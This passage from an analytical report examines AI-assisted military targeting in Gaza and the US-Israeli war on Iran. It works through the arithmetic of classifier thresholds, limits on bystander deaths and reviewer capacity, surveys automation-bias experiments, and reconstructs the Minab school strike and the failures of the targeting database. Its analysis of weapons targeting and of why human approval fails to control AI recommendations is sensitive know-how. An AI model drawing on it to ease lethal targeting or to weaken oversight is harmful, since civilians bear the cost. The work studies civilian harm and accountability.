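| Strikes as A. described them | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| Perfect classification, same rules | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Same classification, five others in each home | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| Same classification, each man struck alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Perfect classification would reduce civilian deaths by 11 per cent, because it would spare the 100 misidentified men and the 1,000 people at home with them. Those 1,000 people died both because the men were misclassified and because a rule allowed the army to bomb houses with other people inside. Attacking men only when they were alone would prevent 99 per cent of civilian deaths without more accurate classification, although the army would probably find far fewer chances to strike.

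A.'s figure of ten other people in each home was an illustration, not a measured average. According to UN figures in Abraham's report, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families, or between four and five per family. If each home held four other people, perfect classification would still prevent only about 12 per cent of the deaths.

Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* describes an investigation of Israeli intelligence data that put the civilian share of deaths in the first 19 months of the war at 83 per cent. The share would have been 10 per cent if every strike had killed only its target and a tenth of the targets had been civilians. However, the 83 per cent covers every kind of attack, not just those that involved Lavender, and it depends on how many of the dead fighters the army had identified.

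The limits on incidental deaths also imply a value for civilian life. If classification is 90 per cent accurate and 15 other people are in the house, a strike kills on average 0.9 fighters and 15.1 civilians. An officer who thinks this worthwhile must value the death of one junior fighter at more than about 17 civilian lives. At the limit of 20 bystanders, the figure is about 22. But an officer who believed that killing a civilian does nine times as much harm as killing a fighter does good could not approve a strike expected to kill even one bystander, however high the target's score.

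Part of this difference is defensible. The law has separate rules for attacking civilians and for harming them incidentally, and many ethicists think it worse to aim at an innocent person than to foresee that he will die. But a force that set its threshold at 90 and its limit on incidental deaths at 15 would value a civilian about 150 times more highly in setting the threshold than in setting the limit. Raising the threshold to 95 would do little to protect bystanders.

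More accurate weapons don't necessarily make a strike discriminate. Sylvia explains that a precise bomb is likely to hit its aim point, while a discriminate strike harms only the target. A guided 900-kilogram bomb can land exactly where the pilot intended and still kill people hundreds of metres away.

### When more targets cancel out better review

In the opening example of 1,000 candidates, flagging 60 per cent of the civilians (f) and catching 70 per cent of those flagged (c) reduced the number struck from 100 to 58, or by 42 per cent for each candidate. The increase in candidates that would cancel this reduction is:

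1 ÷ (1 − f × c) = 1 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 1.72

With about 1,724 candidates, the force strikes 100 civilians again. Above that number, it strikes more than it did without flags.

This assumes that the share of civilians on the list stays the same and that reviewers remain as effective. If the force finds the extra candidates by lowering its threshold, and the share of civilians rises from 10 to 15 per cent, only 1,149 candidates are enough to cancel the benefit. If the share stays at 10 per cent but busier reviewers catch 40 per cent of the flagged civilians instead of 70, it takes about 1,316 candidates.

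When incidental deaths are counted, an even smaller increase in the number of candidates is enough to offset the benefit of flags. Suppose every strike also kills two bystanders. Without flags, 1,000 strikes kill 2,000 bystanders and 100 misidentified civilians. With flags, reviewers cancel 42 strikes, and the remaining 958 kill 1,916 bystanders and 58 misidentified civilians. The total falls by only 6 per cent, from 2,100 to 1,974, so just over 6 per cent more candidates would offset the reduction.

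A commander could object that the larger campaign also achieves more. Not counting bystanders, the force strikes 1,800 fighters and 116 civilians with flags and 2,000 candidates, compared with 900 fighters and 100 civilians under the old system. The number of civilians struck per fighter falls by more than 40 per cent, although 16 more civilians die. If the extra strikes also shortened the war, the final toll might be lower. Whether flags reduce harm therefore depends partly on whether civilian deaths are counted per fighter struck or in total, which is the figure that matters to the people living under the bombing.

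The law of armed conflict is mostly applied to attacks one at a time, so it does little to limit the added civilian harm from carrying out more of them. A force could go from 1,000 strikes to 2,000, approve each one under the same standard, and never have to justify the increase.

### The pace in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza, the demand for more targets came from Israel's leadership. Two days into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told ministers that aircraft had already hit 1,500 targets, according to an Israeli newspaper account retold in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. By the 35th day, the army had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

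That works out at around 430 a day, compared with fewer than 150 in 2014. The daily pace was at least 2.9 times as high, well above the 1.7 in the worked example, but the two ratios measure different things because the army counted targets attacked, not candidates considered. Nobody outside the army knows what share of the candidates were civilians or how many of those civilians the reviewers caught. The two wars also had different aims, and Israel might have bombed much more heavily in 2023 even without new software.

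Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes a similar judgement from the scholars Renic and Schwarz, that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems". The timing supports a more limited claim, that software probably helped the army to keep going after it had used up its initial targets. The army struck about 750 targets a day in the first two days and about 410 a day over the next 33, so the fastest bombing came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. The Gospel was already in use by then, and an earlier RUSI commentary noted that media and military sources both credited it with producing targets much faster than analysts could.

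"I don't care about targets," Netanyahu reportedly answered Halevi. "Bring down buildings." This makes it harder to say what would have happened without the software, because a government with that attitude might have ordered heavy bombing without any list. But if commanders had insisted on an approved target for every strike, the time analysts needed to investigate each one would have limited the bombing, and software removed much of that limit. The main weakness in treating policy and technology as separate causes is that the army could decide to target every junior member of Hamas but could act on that decision only if it had a quick way of finding them.

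The campaign in Iran began even faster. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, O'Connor reports, or roughly 410 a day after the first day. There is no similar campaign without AI to compare it with. If strikes had risen fivefold, as Maven's reported capacity did, flags and reviewers together would have had to catch 80 per cent of the civilians on the list to keep misidentification deaths level. But the average number of strikes was far below even Maven's earlier capacity of around 1,000 targets a day, so the software probably did not limit the pace.

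By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". A force running short of targets can slow down, gather new intelligence or accept more doubtful targets, as B. said the officers did in Gaza by lowering the threshold.

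## Whether human reviewers catch the errors in flagged targets

Flagging a target can prevent civilian harm only if a reviewer notices the classification error. Armed forces have too few reviewers to examine every candidate target closely, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to refer for review.

### Which cases are worth a review

The standard rule for when a system should refer a case to a person comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's rule, the system refers the case when the expected loss from deciding now is greater than the loss from a review.

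Suppose that a wrongful strike costs 9 and a missed fighter costs 1, the weighting that gave a threshold of 90 per cent. If p is the probability that a candidate is a fighter, striking him now has an expected cost of 9 × (1 − p), and leaving him alone has an expected cost of p. Without a review, the force would choose the smaller of the two. If a perfect review costs r, the system should refer him when:

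min(9 × (1 − p), p) > r

If the penalty for each review is set at 0.2, the system refers everyone scored from 20 to about 98. Raising the penalty to 0.8 narrows that range to between 80 and about 91.

| Score | Expected cost of striking | Expected cost of leaving alone | If a review costs 0.2 | If a review costs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.10 | 0.10 | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 50 | 4.50 | 0.50 | Review | Leave alone |
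| 85 | 1.35 | 0.85 | Review | Review |
| 95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Review | Strike |
| 99 | 0.09 | 0.99 | Strike | Strike |

When reviews take more resources, the force leaves alone everyone scored between 20 and 80 without reviewing them. It misses some fighters that way but kills no extra civilians. However, it also endangers civilians by striking people scored between 91 and 98 without a review. If 1,000 candidates score 95 and the scores are well calibrated, 50 of them are civilians. A perfect review would save all 50, but the force would review them only when reviews take fewer resources.

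The cost of a review is mostly the reviewer's time, which could have gone to other cases. It therefore rises when the list of candidates grows faster than the staff, even if each review takes no longer than before. If that cost rose above 0.9, the rule would refer nobody, since even the most doubtful candidate, scored 90, has an expected cost of only 0.9. A force could avoid this by refusing to strike anyone in the wider band until a reviewer was free. It would then lose targets when short of staff, but civilians would keep their protection.

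Real reviewers miss some civilians and reject some fighters. If they catch a share c of the civilians and wrongly reject a share w of the fighters, reviewing someone the force would otherwise strike is worthwhile only when:

c × 9 × (1 − p) − w × p > r

For a candidate scored 95, suppose a review is worth doing only if the left side exceeds 0.2. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of civilians and never reject a fighter, the left side is 0.315 and the review is worth doing. If they catch only 40 per cent, it falls to 0.18 and the review isn't worth doing. It is also too low, at 0.17, if they catch 70 per cent of civilians but reject 15 per cent of fighters.

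Automation bias lowers c. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. This usually raises w, and it can also lead directly to civilian deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

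### Experiments with aircraft

The most relevant experiments gave the same task to two groups of people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave it to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten more rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some features obscured.

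In eight of the nine versions of a round, participants gave an answer, then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They also described the AI or analyst either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the AI's advice, those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. If knowledge causes this pattern, a short introduction to AI could lead sceptical reviewers to trust it too much.

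In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
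| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which the advice was wrong (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

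The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the adjusted figures, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap. The rates of changing answers are less certain because they are about twice as high in the paper's summary statistics as in its text, though the gap between the groups is similar.

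Reviewers with a low rate of automation bias can still miss many errors, because they also make mistakes on their own. The practice rounds allow a rough estimate. If cadets in the main rounds were right 77 per cent of the time before seeing any advice, and wrong advice then changed the answer in 8.3 per cent of rounds, they were right in about 69 per cent of the rounds in which the AI was wrong. The same calculation gives about 34 per cent for the public. Both figures are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit and nothing in the pictures was hidden.

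The cadets' 69 per cent is close to the 70 per cent assumed for c in the opening example, but it applies to recognising aircraft. The public's poor result may be due more to lack of skill than to misplaced trust. They were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and they conclude that both groups were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. This is the paper's weakest result. The percentages are based on 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is about what we would expect if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who were already right had no reason to switch, but they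 would then count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer, so it gives no usable estimate of w.

### Whether stated confidence helps

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whereas the description made little difference to comparable members of the public. In the full sample of 9,000, however, people did change their answers more often for the well-tested adviser.

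Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response would be sensible outside the laboratory, where a system that has passed more tests is usually better. In the experiment, though, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. The description still made the cadets agree with it more often. A supplier that exaggerated its testing could make a targeting cell agree with its system more often in the same way.

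A score beside each target is more useful to a reviewer than a description of the whole system, because it shows which classifications to doubt. Friedman and colleagues found that people who saw numerical estimates were more cautious than people who saw vague words, so showing scores need not make reviewers reckless. But reviewers can improve on an automatic cutoff score only if they have information the software lacks. If both have only the same blurred drone picture, a score of 60 alerts the reviewer to a doubtful case, but looking harder at the picture may not resolve the doubt. The reviewer will then tend to approve the high scores and reject the low ones, which the software could have done alone.

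Researchers could test whether reviewers catch errors in flagged targets by showing one group no score, a second group the score from the start, and a third group the score only after they had recorded their own answer. They would need to count the errors each group caught. If they measured only how closely reviewers' trust followed the scores, they could report success even if no more civilians survived.

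Overall accuracy can also be a misleading measure of a reviewer's performance. Suppose the software flags 100 people, of whom 90 are fighters and ten are civilians. A reviewer who approves every target is 90 per cent accurate. A second reviewer who rejects five of the civilians but also eight of the fighters is 87 per cent accurate. If a missed fighter counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful strike as nine, the second reviewer prevents 45 units of harm and causes eight.

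*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes a non-military experiment in which participants made predictions with the help of recommendations. Letting them adjust the recommendations raised their preference for an algorithm by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. They adjusted the algorithm's recommendations less than almost identical ones from another source, and their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. People may therefore accept a system because they can correct it, and then correct it badly. The experiment doesn't show whether human review of targets would save civilians, since such a review can reduce overall accuracy and still be worth having.

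### Cases without a flag

Flags may also change how carefully people look at whatever isn't flagged. Researchers call it an error of omission when someone fails to act because a machine gave no alert. The aircraft task couldn't measure such errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, offers indirect evidence. It found that people made more automation bias errors when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 97 per cent of a system's unflagged targets are real, a reviewer will meet a mistake about once in 33 cases and may soon stop expecting one. More accurate software could therefore make reviewers less careful. The online journal Just Security also warns that people may lose skills as they come to rely on AI, which would further weaken their independent judgement.

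The benefit of flags could disappear if analysts treat unflagged candidates as cleared. Suppose that, without flags, analysts briefly check all candidate targets and catch 45 of the 100 civilians among them. Software then flags 60 of those 100 civilians, and analysts catch 70 per cent of the flagged ones, or 42. If they still check unflagged candidates as before, they catch another 18, for a total of 60. If they approve unflagged candidates without checking them, the total is 42, three fewer than without flags.

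A commander could test whether reviewers catch errors by slipping old cases with known answers in among the unflagged cases and counting how many of the civilians the reviewers catch. Reviewers who know such cases exist might also stay more alert.

### From a survey to a targeting cell

The aircraft task involved no civilians. A participant who wrongly answered "enemy" would have endangered a friendly pilot. In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough to answer correctly, whereas a drone image seldom shows whether a man belongs to an armed group and can't show his role in one.

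The AI's advice was also wrong in about half of the rounds, so anyone who noticed would have grown suspicious of it. Real targeting software is probably right far more often, and given Lyell and Coiera's finding, staff who use an accurate system every day could be more prone to automation bias than the cadets were. On the other hand, experienced analysts know their subject better than a cadet who has done five practice rounds, and they can sometimes ask a colleague or request more surveillance. They may also take more care when lives depend on the answer than the cadets did for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course grade.

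The comparison between the groups can't show that military training caused the difference. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many more people had used AI. The cadets were volunteers from one country and 72 per cent male, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, and argue that the three-year gap introduced no systematic bias, but they do not settle what caused the difference.

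Horowitz and Kahn had justified surveying the public partly by arguing that people who identify aircraft for a living should perform no differently. The later study found a gap of more than two to one between the public and cadets who don't yet do that job. This is a reason not to assume that cadets perform like sergeants or colonels with years in a targeting cell, and Kahn and colleagues call for experiments with both.

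Surveys of individuals also leave out the routines of the unit. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft. The established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made these errors more likely to cause deaths. Even an operator with no automation bias might have struggled to override a default the organisation had chosen.

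Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute errors to standing orders, not to the operator's psychology, when those orders require staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants. They think early reports that checks of Lavender's targets lasted only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders accepted.

### What makes a second look independent

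How much a second review adds depends on how far its mistakes overlap with those of the first. If two reviewers each catch 70 per cent of the civilians wrongly flagged as targets, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss nine of every 100. If the second reviewer misses the same people as the first, both miss 30.

Using different data is the most reliable way to reduce the overlap. If Christo's phone is registered to the wrong man, every reviewer who works from the same file will repeat the mistake, however careful or senior they are. Participants in the aircraft task faced a similar problem in the harder rounds when one of the three features was completely hidden. They couldn't check the advice for themselves, so Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias.

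Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that three members of the US House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July, which would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. This would help with many errors, but a non-AI source isn't necessarily independent. An analyst's written report would qualify even if the analyst had copied the location from Maven. The requirement also wouldn't count a check by a second AI program working from a different sensor, which might be more likely to expose the mistake.

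Reviewers could also judge a case before they see the first score. Participants in the aircraft task always answered before receiving advice and then saw a reminder of their answer. In Maven, the yellow box is already on the screen when the analyst looks at the picture. The experiments may therefore understate automation bias in ordinary use, though neither compared judging before seeing the advice with judging after.

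Hiding the score along with the reasons for a flag can deprive reviewers of useful information, such as the heat map that helped the officer in the German submarine study. A force could have reviewers record an answer first and then show them the score and the reasons, so that they judge independently but still get that information. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best designs push people to verify the machine's output for themselves. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

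Time is easier to measure than the other conditions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that AI processes information faster than any human team, which shortens decision cycles and can give a force an advantage over its adversary. Reviewers will have less time for each target unless the force sets aside some of the saved time for checking. The aircraft studies don't show how much time a reviewer needs, because participants had at most ten seconds to identify each aircraft in the main rounds.

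Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Twenty people on eight-hour shifts work a total of 160 hours a day, which is less than ten minutes for each of the 1,000 targets reported for the first 24 hours in Iran. The Iran campaign presumably had many more staff. But if a force kept even a tenth of the 2,000 as reviewers, one of them could spend more than an hour and a half on each target. In that case, the shortage of time would result from a staffing decision.

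The last condition, authority to refuse, has the least evidence. The aircraft studies tested people who did not answer to a superior, though Kahn and colleagues suggest that experiments with teams could test the effect of orders to trust the software. The Israeli officers' account of superiors shouting for more targets suggests how hard it can be to refuse in practice. Reviewers may also be blamed for an attack that follows a strike they blocked, but they can defend approving a bad strike by pointing to the score.

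GovInsider's opinion piece *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* reports that British government guidance links meaningful oversight to reviewers' expertise, time and authority. The piece adds that what is eventually used should be what the reviewer approved. For a strike, this would mean returning the case to the reviewer if the aim point changes or a family arrives at the house after approval.

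Records of how often reviewers reject flagged targets would help show whether they have the authority to do so. If a sample has shown that a tenth of flagged targets are civilians and a reviewer has approved 500 in a row, that reviewer either can't recognise the mistakes or doesn't feel free to act on them.

### Approval and control in Congress

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The article concludes that the problem is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. Lenta.ru's Russian summary of the article, *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), repeats this conclusion. The hearing was probably the one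 announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose witnesses included Steven Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

Before the hearing, Admiral Cooper of US Central Command had said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. In Task & Purpose, David Deptula distinguished AI that supports the process leading to a strike from AI that controls it.

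Cooper's assurance doesn't address the witnesses' doubts about how much human approval achieves. Deptula's distinction leaves out the case that worries them most, in which the software formally supports a decision that the person has no real means of checking. The speed Cooper describes could still help if staff used the hours they saved for verification.

Vague wording in the rules makes the dispute harder to resolve. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control and warns that requirements for "human oversight" may write vague or inconsistent ideas into regulation. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum on military AI calls for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would carry it out or what it would involve. The House bill would accept "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses of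 AI-enabled weapons, so approval alone would satisfy that clause. The separate duty to verify targets with a non-AI source would do more to protect civilians.

Control could instead be measured by how well reviewers distinguish real targets from civilians. Suppose they approve 98 per cent of the real targets the software proposes and 95 per cent of the civilians it wrongly flags. A human has made every final decision, as Cooper promises, but the reviews have saved only five of every 100 civilians flagged. If the reviewers approved only 30 per cent of the civilians and still approved 98 per cent of the real targets, it would be fair to say they controlled the outcome.

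A reviewer who notices a mistake can prevent the strike only if the warning reaches someone who will act on it. Before the strike on the school in Minab, an analyst's note about changes at the site went unnoticed, according to The Decoder.

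## The Minab school strike and the warnings added afterwards

The school, Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary in southern Iran, stood on land that had once belonged to a military base. US missiles hit it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Commanders had reportedly received warnings that their records of Iranian targets were out of date, but approved the strikes anyway. Central Command has since added more warnings to Maven.

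A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US air strike had hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026) identified 157 victims by name and reached the same figures. None of the children was older than 13. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced 156 deaths, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, replacing an earlier count of 168. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, which probably treats the earlier total as a count of children.

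Staff had begun sending pupils home when the war started, but many parents had half an hour or less to reach the school. A teacher who survived said a second missile hit less than a minute after the first. If the attack had come at night, when the building was empty, the children would have survived even if nobody had corrected the record.

### How the school stayed in the database

In 2013, satellite images showed the school and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, in a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN report. A summary of the same report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua adds that an image from December 2025 appeared to show people playing in the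 yard.

Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) draws on a Bloomberg investigation published in September and mentions a playground and sports markings that had been visible for years. The school also had its own website (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*).

The IRGC still had a naval installation fewer than 100 yards from the school, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The official record therefore correctly identified a base in the area but misplaced its boundary. Satellite images taken after the attack show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, including the one at the school. This suggests that planners treated the old compound as a single target.

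In June, Katrina Manson reported that at least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 while studying possible future targets. The Russian site InoSMI, which published a translation, credits the Wall Street Journal, but the byline and text suggest it came from Bloomberg, where Manson works. The June and September accounts are therefore probably from the same newsroom and don't independently confirm each other. The New York Times had separately reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one person.

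The analyst had entered the note in a system with no link to the official target database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and relies on manual data entry. At least two of the systems in which analysts record what they see in images have never been connected to MIDB. In the years after 2019, staff rechecked the Minab site several times and left the entry unchanged. Each recheck could make the entry look better supported, even though staff had learned nothing new about the building. US senator Kaine (2026) asked the defence secretary in July what formal procedures exist for analysts to report doubts and for staff to review a target once doubts are reported.

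Updating the records was slow, and this site was a low priority. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the data, has historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, according to The New York Times (2026). When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, updating several thousand old targets there took more than a year, Manson reported. Before the Iran war, Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly, so analysts first updated those that most threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Some of the remaining entries relied on ten-year-old information. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that staff had reportedly put hundreds of new locations on potential target lists in the preceding weeks.

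CNN reported that both MIDB and MARS, the system due to replace it, displayed warnings to users that Iranian entries had to be updated before use. Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders ignored these warnings for "expediency". Common Dreams reports that one source said the military "knew within days how the mistake happened".

Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that forces commonly rely on outdated imagery. He still called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards", because the first image of a target is "just the start" of the work.

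### Maven's part in the strike

People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg, for its September investigation, that Maven included the site, which military records still labelled an IRGC facility, among the targets it recommended for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much, which would be automation bias. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes.

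Nobody has reported whether Maven gave the site a confidence score. The staff may have seen only a list of recommended targets, so the idea that a high score misled them is conjecture.

The strike might well have happened without Maven. People had approved the entry repeatedly over several years, and Kaine's letter refers to lists of targets that the military had selected in advance. But a team that spent hours on a list would have had more chances to open a recent image. To choose between these explanations, investigators would need to know when the school first went on a strike list and what anyone looked at afterwards.

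Early coverage also blamed Claude, Anthropic's language model, which works with Maven to identify points of interest. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, and that officials had examined whether any AI model or other technical tool was at fault. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role, and gives more weight to outdated data as a cause.

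The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, since the findings are unpublished, but it fits Bloomberg's account, in which Maven informed a human decision and did not order the attack. If that is right, the strike on the school had the human approval that Admiral Cooper of Central Command has promised as a safeguard for every strike, and that approval did not prevent the error.

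The civilian-harm specialists, who were best placed to notice a school, did not assess the site before the strike, according to Bloomberg, which linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that the team at Central Command lost nine of its ten posts, though this figure needs a better source. At 15 minutes per target, ten specialists could check 1,000 targets in just over three eight-hour days, while one would need more than 31. A specialist who searched for the location online would probably have found the school, but the team could have helped only if commanders had sent it the target list in time.

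### Negligence or something worse

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ...". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues more narrowly that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis for Just Security, also focuses on the failure to verify old DIA data about a building with visible signs of a school, and argues that the law requires the military to learn from the strike and reform.

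Failing to check a target and deliberately attacking civilians are different violations, and the second depends on what the attackers knew or accepted. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the lack of precautions was so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that those responsible at least consciously accepted the risk. Amnesty International (2026) said in March that the attack could count as reckless and indiscriminate, depending on what emerged about the precautions taken.

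CNN's later report of the database warnings strengthens the Asser Institute's argument. The law professor Adil Haque, responding to that report, called the decision to go ahead "inexcusable". But a commander who saw a message attached to Iranian entries in general would have learned that some of them were probably wrong, not that this one was a school. A commander who had read the 2019 note and still approved the strike would be much harder to defend, but according to Manson's sources, the note never reached the commanders.

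### An inquiry that nobody outside has read

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately, but four months later the administration had not directly accepted blame. Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

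Cohen reports that within a week, military analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, DIA analysts normally review all the relevant images and intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered it. Cohen also reports that a general from outside Central Command submitted a report on the strike in April, which Central Command then held on to. A US official defended the delay, saying that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the failures went back years and needed further examination.

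In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Cohen's sources said that only a handful of officers could read the interviews with people involved in the strike, although they might have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

### Flags for low scores and flags for bad records

A flag that depends on a low score would probably have missed the school. Suppose that 98 of every 100 sites recorded as IRGC facilities are military, and the other two have become schools. A program that uses only the record would give all 100 sites a score of 98, so it would flag neither school.

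Now suppose that the program can also read analysts' notes. Analysts have written "looks like a school" about half of the converted sites, but about only one in 200 of the real military ones. Before the program reads the note, the odds that a site is military are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. For a site with such a note, they become:

49 × (0.005 ÷ 0.5) = 0.49

Odds of 0.49 to 1 are a probability of about 33 per cent, so adding one sentence to the program's input has lowered the score from 98 to 33. In practice nobody knows the rates in this calculation, so a force could use a simpler rule and flag every site about which two sources disagree, whatever its score.

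A probabilistic classification can also account for the age of a record. If 2 per cent of military sites pass into civilian use each year, an entry that was 99 per cent reliable when last checked falls below 90 per cent within five years and to 81 per cent after ten. A force that uses a threshold of 90 per cent would then have to recheck any site it had not checked for five years.

| Flag | What sets it off | Likely result at Minab |
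|---|---|---|
| Low score | Weak or ambiguous evidence | No flag, if the score relied on the official record |
| Old evidence | Too long since the last real check | A flag, much like the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed |
| Conflicting evidence | A note, image or website that contradicts the record | A flag, if the software could read the 2019 note or find the school's website |
| Protected site nearby | A school on a list or map | A flag, if the list included this school |

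The reported warnings in MIDB and MARS flagged old evidence but did not prevent any deaths. Commanders would probably have bypassed another general warning about old data too.

A flag for conflicting evidence might have worked better because it would have marked far fewer sites. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 targets carry a warning about age, and ten of those 600 have become civilian. Reviewing all 600 at 15 minutes each takes 150 hours, and reviewers find one civilian site in every 60 cases. If sources conflict about only 20 targets, including eight of those ten, the review takes five hours and two in every five cases turn out to be civilian. The force would miss the other two civilian sites, but it could complete the review even when time is short.

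This may also help explain why commanders ignored the warnings they had, although CNN's sources mentioned only haste. A warning that appears on most entries in a list doesn't help staff decide where to start.

The New Arab reports that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site but its findings never reached the database. This tool may be the system that held the analyst's note, or it may have produced a second warning. Either way, the evidence existed for years before the strike, and linking the databases would have helped find it more than a better classifier would.

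### The changes to Maven

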